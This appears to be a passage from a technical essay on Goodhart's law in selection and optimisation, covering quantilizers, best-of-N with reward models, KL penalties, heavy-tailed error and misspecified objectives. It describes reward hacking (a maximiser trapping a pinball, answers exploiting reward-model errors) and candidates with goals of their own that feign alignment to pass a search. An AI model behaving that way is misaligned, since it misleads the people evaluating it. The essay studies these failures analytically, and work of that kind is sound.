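The difference is small, and a commenter in *explained simply quantilizers* recommended best-of-N as a simpler method that is almost as good. The commenter thought the important part of Taylor's work was the optimality theorem, not the idea of staying close to a safe source. Developers of language models already use that idea when they train on human feedback, by penalising the model for its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. To calculate this divergence, they take the logarithm of the factor by which training has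 changed each answer's probability, and average it over the answers the new model gives.

A limit on this average is much weaker than a limit on every factor. Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL divergence of best-of-N is at most $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, which earlier papers had mistaken for its exact value. For N = 1,000, this bound is 5.9. A different rule with a KL divergence of 5.9 could make a one-in-a-million outcome happen almost half the time, whereas best-of-1,000 can make it happen at most one time in a thousand.

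### What the limit costs

The table also shows that, if scores reflected true value perfectly, a cautious searcher who allowed a tenfold increase instead of a thousandfold one would give up about 1.6 standard deviations of quality.

The loss is more serious when success is rare, because the limit also applies to good outcomes. If one research plan in a billion would cure a disease, a 0.01-quantilizer finds such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. To succeed reliably, it would need a $q$ of about one in a billion, which could also make a catastrophe a billion times as likely.

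In Armstrong's example, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of around $10^{-100}$ to find an acceptable world. It multiplies the frequency of deceptive worlds by $10^{100}$, from $10^{-120}$ to $10^{-20}$, the same risk as taking the first acceptable world. This risk is tiny only because deceptive worlds are $10^{20}$ times rarer than acceptable ones in the source. A quantilizer is both safe and useful when catastrophes are much rarer than successes in its source.

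### Where the guarantee fails

Taylor's guarantee assumes that whatever the criterion leaves out can only make an action worse. Carey dropped this assumption. Suppose half the actions in a source have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100, so the hidden effects average zero. A 0.5-quantilizer might select all the harmful actions. If hidden benefits have an upper limit, a weaker guarantee remains. If hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden harms are not, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has the best guarantee, and nothing in between does. If both are unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

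Another difficulty, which MIRI noted, is that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster takes five unusual steps in a row, each of which people take one time in ten. People would cause it once in 100,000 attempts, if the steps are independent. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer at every step may take the unusual action each time, making the disaster certain. If it applies the quantilizer to whole five-step plans instead, the risk is at most one in 10,000.

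*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing there is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The extension assumes that the harms from repeated decisions are independent, which is not true in the five-step disaster.

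Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, each with a criterion that differed from true performance:

- In Mountain Car, the agent should drive to a finish line as quickly as possible, but the criterion rewarded being far to the right. An agent trained to maximise it stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay up and move forward, but the criterion rewarded leaning forward. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over.
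- In Video Pinball, the criterion was the game's score. The maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely, and Carey's measure of true performance subtracted a penalty for this.

The quantilizers learned to imitate the best-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations. The sets ranged from 380 games of Video Pinball to 3,835 attempts at Hopper. The quantilizers' true performance was higher than the maximisers' in all three tasks. The quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also did much better in Hopper than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Taylor's guarantee applied only in Video Pinball. Carey pointed out that the agents could only approximate a true quantilizer because they had only a sample of the source, so the guarantee might not carry over.

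These results support selecting less strongly than a maximiser does, but they are weak evidence for selecting at all. A proponent of risk-averse AI, commenting on a Forethought newsletter, says that how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem. Under risk aversion, a related idea, an AI still maximises expected utility but values each further gain less than the last.

### When deceptive candidates are common

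All of these rules depend on where the candidates come from. If an adversary supplies them, both satisficing and quantilizing fail. Quantilizing still multiplies the base rate of bad outcomes by at most $1/q$, but the adversary has set that base rate.

Satisficing can also fail without an adversary, if worlds run by an AI with botched good intentions are common. If four such worlds pass inspection for each one run by an AI that gets everything right, the first acceptable world is a botched one 80% of the time, whatever the pool size. A quantilizer is no safer. If botched worlds make up 1% of the source, the upper limit on a 0.01-quantilizer's chance of choosing one is 100%.

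In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) gave a reason to expect deceptive candidates even when nobody puts them there. If a search space is rich enough to contain agents, some candidates may have goals of their own. Such a candidate has an incentive to appear to share the searcher's goals, because otherwise the search will reject it. The number of deceptive candidates then depends on how many agents the space contains and how capable they are, so there is no reason to assume it is as small as in Armstrong's example.

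A satisficer might also create a maximiser, since handing a task to a maximiser is an effective way to get an acceptable result. MIRI argued that a quantilizer can avoid this. If people would build a maximiser in only one case in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer would build one in at most one case in ten million. Here too, the protection depends on how rarely people would build one.

### Softer selection for language models

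Developers often use best-of-N with language models. The model writes N answers to a question, a trained network called a *reward model* scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analysed this procedure with an imperfect reward model in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They measured the reward model's quality by its average squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, over answers from the language model.

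The limit on best-of-N also applies to these errors. The average squared error among selected answers is at most $N\varepsilon^2$, so the average size of an error is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With four candidates, the average error in the selected answer's score is at most 0.1. With 400, the limit is 1, which is the whole scale. A reward model can therefore be accurate on typical answers and very inaccurate on the selected ones. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N can do as well as any method if N is chosen well and the source gives good answers enough probability, but that its results get worse once N passes a critical size.

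They also proved that no method can avoid the problem entirely. A target is a desirable way of answering, and they measure how hard it is to reach as the average factor by which it raises the probability of the answers it gives. Sampling only from the truly best 1% of answers, for example, has a factor of 100. For targets with a factor of up to 100, there are cases in which every method falls short by at least $2.5\,\varepsilon$.

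Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, accepts or rejects each answer at random, with a probability that depends on its score. It penalises the same average factor, so beyond a certain point a larger pool no longer makes the selection stronger. They proved that it matches the best achievable guarantee and doesn't get worse as N grows. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, its accuracy kept rising or held steady, whereas the accuracy of best-of-N rose at first and then fell.

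A gentler modification keeps N fixed and chooses the final answer partly at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses this method, called *soft best-of-N*, in which a parameter $\beta$ sets how much the score counts. If the reward model is accurate, the paper's bound on true reward is best for ordinary best-of-N. If selection exploits the reward model's errors, a larger $\beta$ raises both the possible gain and the damage from those errors, and the bound is best at some intermediate value. A developer could calculate that value if they knew the size of the errors. Otherwise, they would have to find it by checking answers against something more reliable than the reward model.

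## Raising the threshold when errors are unrelated to true value

Raising the threshold increases the share of bad outcomes among those that pass exactly when the newly excluded outcomes are bad less often than those that still pass. If the threshold rises very slightly, the newly excluded outcomes all have practically the same score.

Let $m(c) = P(A < a \mid B = c)$ be the bad share among outcomes that score exactly $c$, or the *marginal bad share*. If scores have a density $f$, the bad share $s(c)$ among accepted outcomes changes with the threshold at the rate

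$$s'(c) = \frac{f(c)}{P(B \geq c)}\,\bigl[s(c) - m(c)\bigr].$$

The fraction is positive, so the bad share rises exactly when $m(c) < s(c)$. It can rise even if nearly every outcome at the threshold is good, as long as the outcomes above it are bad slightly more often. But if the marginal bad share never rises with the score, the bad share can't rise either.

Which of these happens depends on the criterion's errors. The simplest model, which is also the one behind regressional Goodhart, is $B = A + X$, where the error $X$ is independent of $A$. An outcome's true value then gives no information about the error in its score.

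If errors are independent of true value, that alone ensures that the bad share can't exceed the base rate, which is the share expected from picking at random from the source. An outcome with true value $v$ passes the threshold $c$ if its error is at least $c - v$. A better outcome can pass with a smaller error, so good outcomes pass at least as often as bad ones at any threshold. The same limit holds for best-of-N, because a higher score never lowers a candidate's chance of being picked. Within that limit, a strict search in this model can still find a larger share of bad outcomes than a moderate one.

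### Normal error

Suppose A and X both follow a standard normal distribution, and an outcome is bad if its true value is below zero. Then half of the outcomes in the source are bad. Among outcomes with score $b$, true value averages $b/2$ with a standard deviation of 0.71, so each is bad with probability $\Phi(-b/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Score | Bad at exactly this score | Bad at this score or above | Average true value at this score | Gap between score and average true value |
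|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 24% | 12% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8% | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 | 2 |

An outcome that scores 4 has an average true value of only 2, but that is still almost three standard deviations above the line. As the score rises, it overstates the true value by more on average, but the outcome becomes less likely to fall below the line.

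Best-of-N is also safe here. In this example, the chance that an outcome is bad equals the fraction of the source that scores higher than it. On average, $1/(N+1)$ of the source scores higher than the top scorer among N candidates, so the top scorer is bad with probability $1/(N+1)$. With 1,000 candidates, that is about 0.1%.

The top scorer is usually not the best candidate. Its true value averages 2.3, while the best true value in the pool averages 3.2. Many candidates have true values around 2, and the one with the most favorable error is likely to outscore the few with true values around 3. The search usually misses the best outcome but almost never returns a bad one, which is the distinction the commenter drew.

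A noisier criterion slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it. If the error has three times the standard deviation of true value, the correlation between A and B is 0.32. An outcome that scores three standard deviations above the mean has a 16% chance of being bad, still far below 50%.

### When a higher score never means a worse outcome

The same holds for other distributions if large errors become rare fast enough. A density is *log-concave* if the graph of its logarithm never bends upwards. The normal, uniform, exponential and logistic distributions all have log-concave densities.

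Suppose competent applicants have a true value of 70 and incompetent ones 40. To score 80, they need 10 and 40 points of luck respectively. To score 90, they need 20 and 50. The odds that an applicant with score $c$ is competent are

$$\frac{P(A=70)}{P(A=40)} \times \frac{f_X(c-70)}{f_X(c-40)},$$

where $f_X$ is the density of the error. If that density is log-concave, going from 40 to 50 points of luck reduces it by at least as large a factor as going from 10 to 20. The incompetent applicants therefore lose at least as much ground as the competent ones, and the odds at 90 are at least as good as at 80.

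Bradley Efron proved a general theorem of this kind in 1965. In Saumard and Wellner's version (*Efron's monotonicity property for measures on R^2*, 2017), if A and X are independent and both log-concave, $P(A > a \mid A + X = s)$ never falls as $s$ rises. The argument about the two kinds of applicant needs only the error to be log-concave, so A can have any distribution. Then neither the marginal bad share nor the bad share ever rises with the score.

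With independent, log-concave error, narrowing the search by raising the threshold never increases the share of disappointing or horrific worlds it finds, wherever the searcher draws the line $a$.

Efron's theorem also covers sums of more than two parts. As Daduna and Szekli (1996) state it in *A queueing theoretical proof of increasing property of Polya frequency functions*, the average of any increasing function of the parts rises with their total. Suppose a test score is the sum of an applicant's accuracy, speed and luck, and these are independent and log-concave. Then higher scorers are, on average, at least as accurate and as fast as lower scorers. Selecting for a high score doesn't sacrifice accuracy or speed on average, because the parts don't trade off against each other and each adds to the score.

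Exponential error is the borderline case, since the logarithm of its density is a straight line. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analysed it in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, with true value spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The average true value of accepted outcomes rises with the threshold at first, then stays level however high the threshold goes. If the error averages 0.1, for example, the plateau begins once only the top 10% pass. True value then averages 0.90, and 0.7% of accepted outcomes have a true value below 0.5.

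On the plateau, score and true value are independent among the accepted outcomes, so the commenter's simple model, in which A and B are unrelated within the acceptable set, is exactly right. Any accepted outcome, including the highest scorer, is on average much better than a random draw from the source.

### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. If the tail instead falls as the inverse cube of the distance from the mean, about half of the values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5, and about half of those above 40 are also above 50.

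*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, 2023) explains that if A and X are both normal, a very high score usually comes from a moderately high value of each, because extreme values of either are so improbable. If both are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from the one with the heavier tail.

Their theorem has three assumptions besides $B = A + X$:

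- True value has a finite average and is independent of the error.
- The error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large.
- The tail of true value is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a linear factor, so that $t^p\,P(A>t)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero for some $p > 1$.

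The conclusion is that

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[A \mid B \geq t] = E[A].$$

With a strict enough threshold, the average accepted outcome is no better than the average outcome from the source. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) contains the full proof.

The proof relies mainly on a heavy tail being nearly flat far out. Suppose the probability of an error larger than some distance is inversely proportional to the cube of that distance, and the threshold is 1,000. An outcome worth 2 needs an error of at least 998 to pass, and an outcome worth −2 needs at least 1,002. The better outcome is only 1.2% more likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence of which one it is. Outcomes worth about 1,000 can pass without a large error, but the third assumption makes them too rare to affect the average. For the same reason, the share of bad outcomes among those that pass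 returns to the base rate.

"Catastrophic" here means no better than random. In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Kwa and Thomas compared this usage to "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, where a model trained on a second task completely loses its ability at the first. Under their assumptions, results can't be much worse than random, which the ceiling on the bad share also implies.

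The bad share can also approach a limit between zero and the base rate. Suppose true value and error both have power-law tails, and a fraction $q$ of extremely high scores are due to error. The outcomes with those scores are otherwise typical of the source, so they are bad at the base rate. The rest are excellent, so the overall bad share approaches $q$ times the base rate. If the tails are identical, $q$ is one half. If true value has a much heavier tail than error, $q$ is zero and so is the limit.

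The statisticians Philip Dawid, in 1973, and Anthony O'Hagan, in 1979, studied this behaviour long before anyone applied it to AI. They considered what a Bayesian should conclude from an extreme observation. If the measurement error has a heavier tail than the prior distribution, the Bayesian should treat a sufficiently extreme observation as an outlier and go back to the prior. A searcher who reasoned this way would lower their estimate of an outcome once its score became implausibly high.

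### How far selection can go before it does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang examined a case in which true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected items increases, then drops sharply and ends at the average without selection. The limit alone doesn't show the threshold at which the drop begins.

Suppose that values below 0.5 are bad and that the error exceeds $x$ with probability $(0.01/x)^{2.5}$ for $x \geq 0.01$. The criterion tracks true value very closely in the source, with a correlation of 0.999. At a threshold of 0.8, 22% of outcomes pass, and about one in 7,000 of those is bad. At 1.1, one outcome in 4,900 passes, and 4% of those are bad. At 2, one in 230,000 passes, and 30% of those are bad. At 5, one in four million passes, and 43% of those are bad.

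El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found that score and true value can become negatively correlated among the accepted outcomes. In this example, an outcome worth 0 needs an error of at least 2 to pass a threshold of 2, and errors that large average 3.3, so the outcomes worth 0 that pass have an average score of 3.3. An outcome worth 1 needs an error of at least 1, and errors that large average 1.7, so those that pass have a lower average score of 2.7. But an outcome worth 1 is still almost six times as likely to pass as one worth 0, so the accepted outcomes can be better than the source even when score and true value are negatively correlated among them.

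For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggested a rough limit on selection. If the correlation between score and true value in the source is $\rho$, accepting a smaller fraction of outcomes than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. The limit is about the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, score and true value stay clearly correlated until selection accepts only about one outcome in 50 billion.

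The rule is about correlation, and it is very cautious if the aim is to avoid bad outcomes. In the example above, following it would mean stopping the search at the top 5%, where about 0.03% of accepted outcomes are bad. The damage also starts at a higher threshold if true value has a power-law tail too. In one of their calculations, where the error had the thicker tail, the correlation turned negative only when about one outcome in four million passed the threshold.

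### One random flaw in a thousand

A simpler example shows the same rise and fall without a power law. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution and outcomes below zero are bad. The criterion gives a random 0.1% of outcomes a score of 10 and scores the rest at exactly their true value. In the hiring example, a fault in the marking software might give full marks to one applicant in a thousand at random.

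| Threshold | Outcomes accepted | Bad share | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.3% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 21% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 48% | 0.13 |

Above a threshold of 0, every outcome exactly at the threshold has a correct score and is therefore good, so the marginal bad share is zero. Raising the threshold removes only good outcomes and keeps all the outcomes with flawed scores, half of which are bad. By a threshold of 4, almost all accepted outcomes have flawed scores, and the bad share has risen nearly back to the base rate. It can't exceed the base rate because good and bad outcomes are equally likely to have flawed scores. If every outcome with a flawed score were bad, the bad share would approach 100%.

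Between thresholds 0 and 4, a narrower search does find a larger share of bad outcomes. The share in the strictest search in the table is almost 500 times the share in the search at 0, even though nobody has manipulated anything and true value and appearance don't compete. Armstrong's advice to settle for an acceptable outcome is good here. The commenter would also be right that the strict search does no worse than a random draw from everything.

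The best threshold depends on what the searcher wants. Raising it from 0 to 2 makes the bad share about 20 times as large but almost triples the average true value. A firm that can easily dismiss a bad hire might prefer 2, while one that can't recover from a single bad hire should prefer 0.

When a search picks the candidate with the top score, the chance that its pick is bad rises quickly as the pool grows. The top scorer is bad about 0.6% of the time in a pool of ten, about 5% in a pool of 100 and about 32% in a pool of 1,000. With normal error, the top scorer in a pool of 1,000 is bad only 0.1% of the time.

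This pattern can occur without a heavy tail. Suppose the fault adds 10 points to a score instead of replacing it with 10. The error is now independent of true value and never larger than 10. For errors with tails this light, Kwa and colleagues proved that the average true value of the outcomes that pass grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that true value has no upper limit. The bad share must also eventually approach zero. Yet up to a threshold of 4 the figures are almost the same as in the table, and at 8 the bad share is still 49%. It then falls to 41% at 9 and zero at 10, where even an outcome that gets the extra points must be good to pass.

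A true theorem about very strict thresholds can therefore mislead a searcher who uses an ordinary one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw something similar in numerical calculations with log-normal error, where average true value rose, fell and rose again as the threshold increased. They had no proof and cautioned that the calculations might not be reliable.

### Do real errors fit the model?

Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of scores from two reward models, a small OpenAssistant model and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They gave each model 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the units of text that language models process, and also gave Starling 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that Starling would score very highly, but found none that scored high enough to matter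 for their results.

The tests suggest that the errors are light-tailed but can't establish it, because they measured scores rather than errors and because sampling gives little information about very rare inputs. Kwa and colleagues also warned that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

Heavy tails would defeat the penalty on KL divergence that developers use to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Suppose an answer scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A model could raise the probability of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Its average score would rise by about 1.5, but the KL divergence would be only 0.013, and 99.9% of its answers would be as before. At a threshold above 1,000, the same gain would require even less KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that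 for any heavy-tailed score there are models with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The true value of these models may be no higher than the original model's.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Other researchers had found that strong selection on small reward models reduces true quality, which light-tailed, independent error would not explain. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on true value. Kwa and Thomas had already expected this in human ratings of research plans, because more complicated plans can have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate.

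It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets readers the exercise of finding a case where they do, but selection still makes things worse. In one solution, true value has density $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-|v|}$, so half of the source is below zero. The criterion is exact for good outcomes. A bad outcome with true value $-d$ scores either $d^2$ or $-d^2-2d$, depending on a coin toss, and these average $-d$, as they should. For any threshold $t \geq 0$, the bad share is

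$$\frac{1}{1+2e^{\sqrt{t}-t}}.$$

The share of bad outcomes is 33% at a threshold of 0, 79% at 4 and 99.5% at 9. It can now exceed the base rate because a very bad outcome is more likely than a good one to get a very high score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that average true value can fall without limit as the threshold rises, even if the errors also have the same variance at every level of true value. In their example, the error's tail is thicker for worse outcomes, so a higher threshold increasingly selects the worst ones.

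## When looking good competes with being good

A strict search can return a larger share of bad outcomes than a moderate one and still do better than no selection. To do worse than no selection, it has to accept bad outcomes more readily than good ones:

$$P(A<a \mid B \geq c) > P(A<a) \iff P(B \geq c \mid A<a) > P(B \geq c \mid A \geq a).$$

Errors that are independent of true value can't cause this, because better outcomes then need less luck to pass. Something has to link high scores with low true value. Bad candidates may hide their flaws, or achieving a high score may use up resources that other good things need.

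### Concealment

Suppose the criterion gives 99.9% of outcomes a score equal to their true value. These values follow a standard normal distribution, and outcomes with values below zero are bad. The other 0.1% of outcomes are all bad and all score 10. In the hiring example, one applicant in a thousand is an embezzler who has bought the answers.

| Threshold | Outcomes accepted | Bad share |
|---|---|---|
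| None | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.23% | 43% |
| 4 | 0.10% | 97% |

The bad share levelled off at the base rate when flaws were random, but here it passes the base rate at a threshold of about 3.1, where the search accepts one outcome in 500. That threshold depends on how rare the concealed outcomes are. If they were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the search could narrow to accepting one outcome in 500,000 before it did worse than a random draw.

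If the firm hires the top scorer, the chance of a bad pick is about 1% with ten candidates, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. Beyond about 700 candidates, the firm would do better to hire at random.

Once nearly all the accepted outcomes have false scores, the bad share is close to the fraction of falsely scored outcomes that are bad. Selection is then worse than no selection only if that fraction is higher than the base rate. Errors by a marking machine give no reason to expect this, but concealment does, because an honest bookkeeper gains less from buying the test answers than someone who couldn't get the job otherwise.

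How bad the source is also matters. Armstrong thought nearly all possible worlds are worthless. In such a source the base rate is already close to 100%, so siren and marketing worlds can't raise the share of bad worlds a search finds much above it. They can still make a strict search worse than a moderate one.

### Apples and bananas on twenty fields

A commenter on Armstrong's post *All I know is Goodhart* described a small model of a trade-off that involves no deception and fits Armstrong's earlier remark about apples and bananas. A farm has 20 fields, of which $x$ grow bananas and $y$ grow apples, so $x + y \leq 20$. True value is $x + 2y$. The owner has always had ten fields of apples and has never noticed that they matter, so the criterion is $x$ alone.

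At first the farm has two fields of bananas and is worth 22. Planting idle land with bananas raises $x$ to 10 and the value to 30. Each further field of bananas replaces a field of apples and lowers the value by one. The value is back to 22 when $x$ is 18, so only the last two fields leave the owner worse off than doing nothing. It ends at 20, when the whole farm grows bananas.

The commenter pointed out that the safe stopping point depends on facts the criterion leaves out. If the farm started with no idle land, pushing for bananas would do harm immediately. If land were unlimited, or if apples were worth less than bananas, it would never do harm.

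It also depends on what happens to the fields without bananas. In the middle column below, apples fill all of them. In the last column, the number of apple fields is random, with every number from zero to $20-x$ equally likely.

| Fields of bananas | Value if apples keep ten fields while they can | Value if apples fill the rest | Average value if apples are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 38 | 20 |
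| 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

As with the cook who gets more time, relaxing the demand for bananas gives the owner more apples only if somebody is already trying to grow them. Apples and bananas compete for land in every column, so competition for resources doesn't by itself make a stricter search worse.

The average in the last column is flat because of the prices. On average, a random farm plants apples on half of the land not used for bananas, and half a field of apples is worth the same as one field of bananas. If apples were worth 3, the average would fall from 30 to 20 as $x$ rose from 0 to 20, and if they were worth 1, it would rise from 10 to 20.

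Even with a flat average, the bad share changes, because farms with more bananas vary less. Their values range from $x$ to $40-x$.

| Fields of bananas | Share worth less than 15 | Share worth less than 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 25% | 60% |
| 14 | 8% | 67% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% |
| 18 or more | 0% | 100% |

A stricter search, which requires more bananas, removes the farms worth less than 15 and also the excellent ones. It suits someone who fears a ruined farm, but not someone who would be disappointed by anything below 22. If farms count as bad below exactly 20, strictness makes no difference.

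### When optimisation drives neglected goods to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about trade-offs of this kind. In their model, a state of the world has $L$ attributes that a person cares about, such as health, leisure or apples. The assumptions are:

- True value $U$ is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- A state $s$ is feasible if $C(s) \leq 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also increases with every attribute. More of one thing therefore always uses up room that another could have had.
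- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The criterion increases with each of the attributes it mentions, but it mentions fewer than $L$.
- A robot changes the world gradually and eventually gets the criterion as high as it can go.

If the process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one slightly, use what that frees up to increase a mentioned attribute, and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell noted that this result may not be bad. On the farm, apples fall to zero and the owner is left with 20, a little less than at the start.

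Their main theorem gives the condition for a bad result. The condition is that, for every level of value $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$, ignoring the minimums, is compact. This loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any incomplete criterion and any level $u$, full optimisation ends at or below $u$, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some $u$, the guarantee fails for some incomplete criterion.

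The proof also shows that a high enough threshold has a bad share of 100%, whatever the source looks like, as long as something in the source passes. By compactness, there is a highest score among the feasible states worth at least $u$. Any feasible state that scores higher must be worth less than $u$, so everything that passes a threshold above that score is bad. Such states exist because the robot can always take a little more from a neglected attribute. On the farm, no state worth 22 or more has over 18 fields of bananas, which is why the last column above reaches 100% there.

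The share of outcomes worth less than 15 never rises, because apples can't fall below zero. If neglecting the apple trees could do damage, so that $y$ could go as low as $-100$ and free more room for bananas, the search would end with $x = 120$ and a value of $-80$. The theorem's "arbitrarily low" results depend on the neglected quantity being able to fall a long way.

The farm also fails the compactness condition, since both kinds of fruit keep the same value however much of them there is. A criterion that mentioned only apples would fill all 20 fields with them and reach the best possible value, 40. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition that rules out such luck. It requires that:

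- each further unit of a good adds less value relative to the room it takes, with the ratio falling towards zero;
- value and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each good;
- the cost of a further unit never falls towards zero.

The condition on diminishing value is plausible for many things people want. The requirement that the terms be separate is harder to accept, because it excludes goods that are useful only in combination.

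In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose revenue and engagement as their criterion. Suppose the system starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. It raises revenue and engagement equally, and once the sum of squares reaches 100, it lowers the other two equally to allow further increases. The total climbs to 20, with 5 of each, then falls to 14.1 by the time diversity and well-being reach zero. They found the same rise and fall for every pair of attributes the designers could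 choose.

Their remedies are consistent with that curve. If the robot must leave the unmentioned attributes unchanged, a suitable criterion rises only when true value does. People can also keep revising the criterion. If the robot wastes nothing, small gains in the score raise true value as long as the criterion mentions the attributes that currently add most value for the room they take. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to mention until all four reach 5. The person must then change the criterion or switch the robot off, which requires knowing about the attributes that the criterion omits.

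The theorem supplies a premise that Armstrong's argument lacked, but only for the far end of the search and only in a world where every good competes with every other. It doesn't show where the turning point is, which could be beyond the reach of any real search.

### Errors that depend on true value

Majka and El-Mhamdi kept the additive model, $B = A + X$, but allowed the error $X$ to depend on the true value. The two cases they worked out gave very different results.

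In one, $A$ and $X$ are jointly normal with variances $v_A$ and $v_X$ and covariance $k$. For a very high threshold $c$,

$$E[A \mid B \geq c] \sim \frac{v_A + k}{v_A + v_X + 2k}\,c.$$

If true value varies more than the error does, the numerator is positive whatever the covariance is, so the average true value rises without limit. This case is benign even though the correlation between score and true value among the accepted outcomes still approaches zero.

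A negative covariance means that the criterion tends to overrate bad outcomes and underrate good ones, yet in the formula it usually raises the average true value at a given threshold. Suppose $v_A = 1$ and $v_X = 0.5$. Outcomes that score 2 have an average true value of 1.33 if the covariance is zero, but 2 if it is $-0.5$. The average is higher because the negative covariance makes high scores rarer. About one outcome in 20 scores at least 2 with zero covariance, compared with about one in 430 with the negative covariance. When selection is equally strong, the negative covariance lowers the average true value. An outcome two standard deviations above the mean score is worth 1.63 on average with zero covariance and 1.41 with the negative covariance.

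In the normal model, selection does harm only if the numerator is negative. This requires the error to vary more than true value and to be strongly negatively correlated with it. The criterion is then negatively correlated with true value across the whole source, so even weak selection does harm, and anyone could discover this by checking the criterion on ordinary cases. A normal model therefore can't produce a criterion that works well at first and becomes harmful as selection gets stronger.

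Their other case can. True value follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the error has a heavy tail that is longer for worse outcomes. The chance that an outcome with true value $g$ has an error above $x$ is

$$P(X > x \mid A = g) = e^{-g\left[(x/\eta)^{b-1}-1\right]}, \qquad x \geq \eta.$$

A worthless outcome is therefore far more likely than a good one to get an enormous score. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that as the threshold $c$ rises, the average true value of accepted outcomes shrinks like $(\eta/c)^{b-1}$ and approaches zero, the lowest possible value. With $\eta = 1$ and $b = 3$, and with a line for "bad" at 0.5, the figures are:

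| Threshold | Outcomes accepted | Bad share | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 39% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 79% | 33% | 1.15 |
| 3 | 32% | 39% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 6% | 67% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.25% | almost 100% | 0.0025 |

At a threshold of 5, two in three accepted outcomes are bad, but the average accepted outcome is still better than the average in the source. Most accepted outcomes are nearly worthless and scored high because of error, while a minority are worth 4 or more. A searcher who tracked only the average would think selection was still helping.

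When errors are independent, a heavier tail is more dangerous, but in this example a larger $b$, which makes the tail lighter, makes true value fall faster. When very large errors are rarer overall, an outcome has to be even closer to worthless to produce one. So a searcher can't use the thickness of the tail to decide how far to go without also knowing how errors relate to true value. The example proves that dependence can be disastrous, but Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed it for that purpose, so it isn't evidence of how often real criteria behave this way.

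### Not knowing which way the criterion errs

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers an agent that knows $B$ but not $W = A - B$, which is what the criterion leaves out. If the agent thinks every possible $W$ is exactly as likely as its opposite, $-W$, then the expected value of $W$ is zero for any course of action. The agent can therefore maximise expected true value by maximising $B$.

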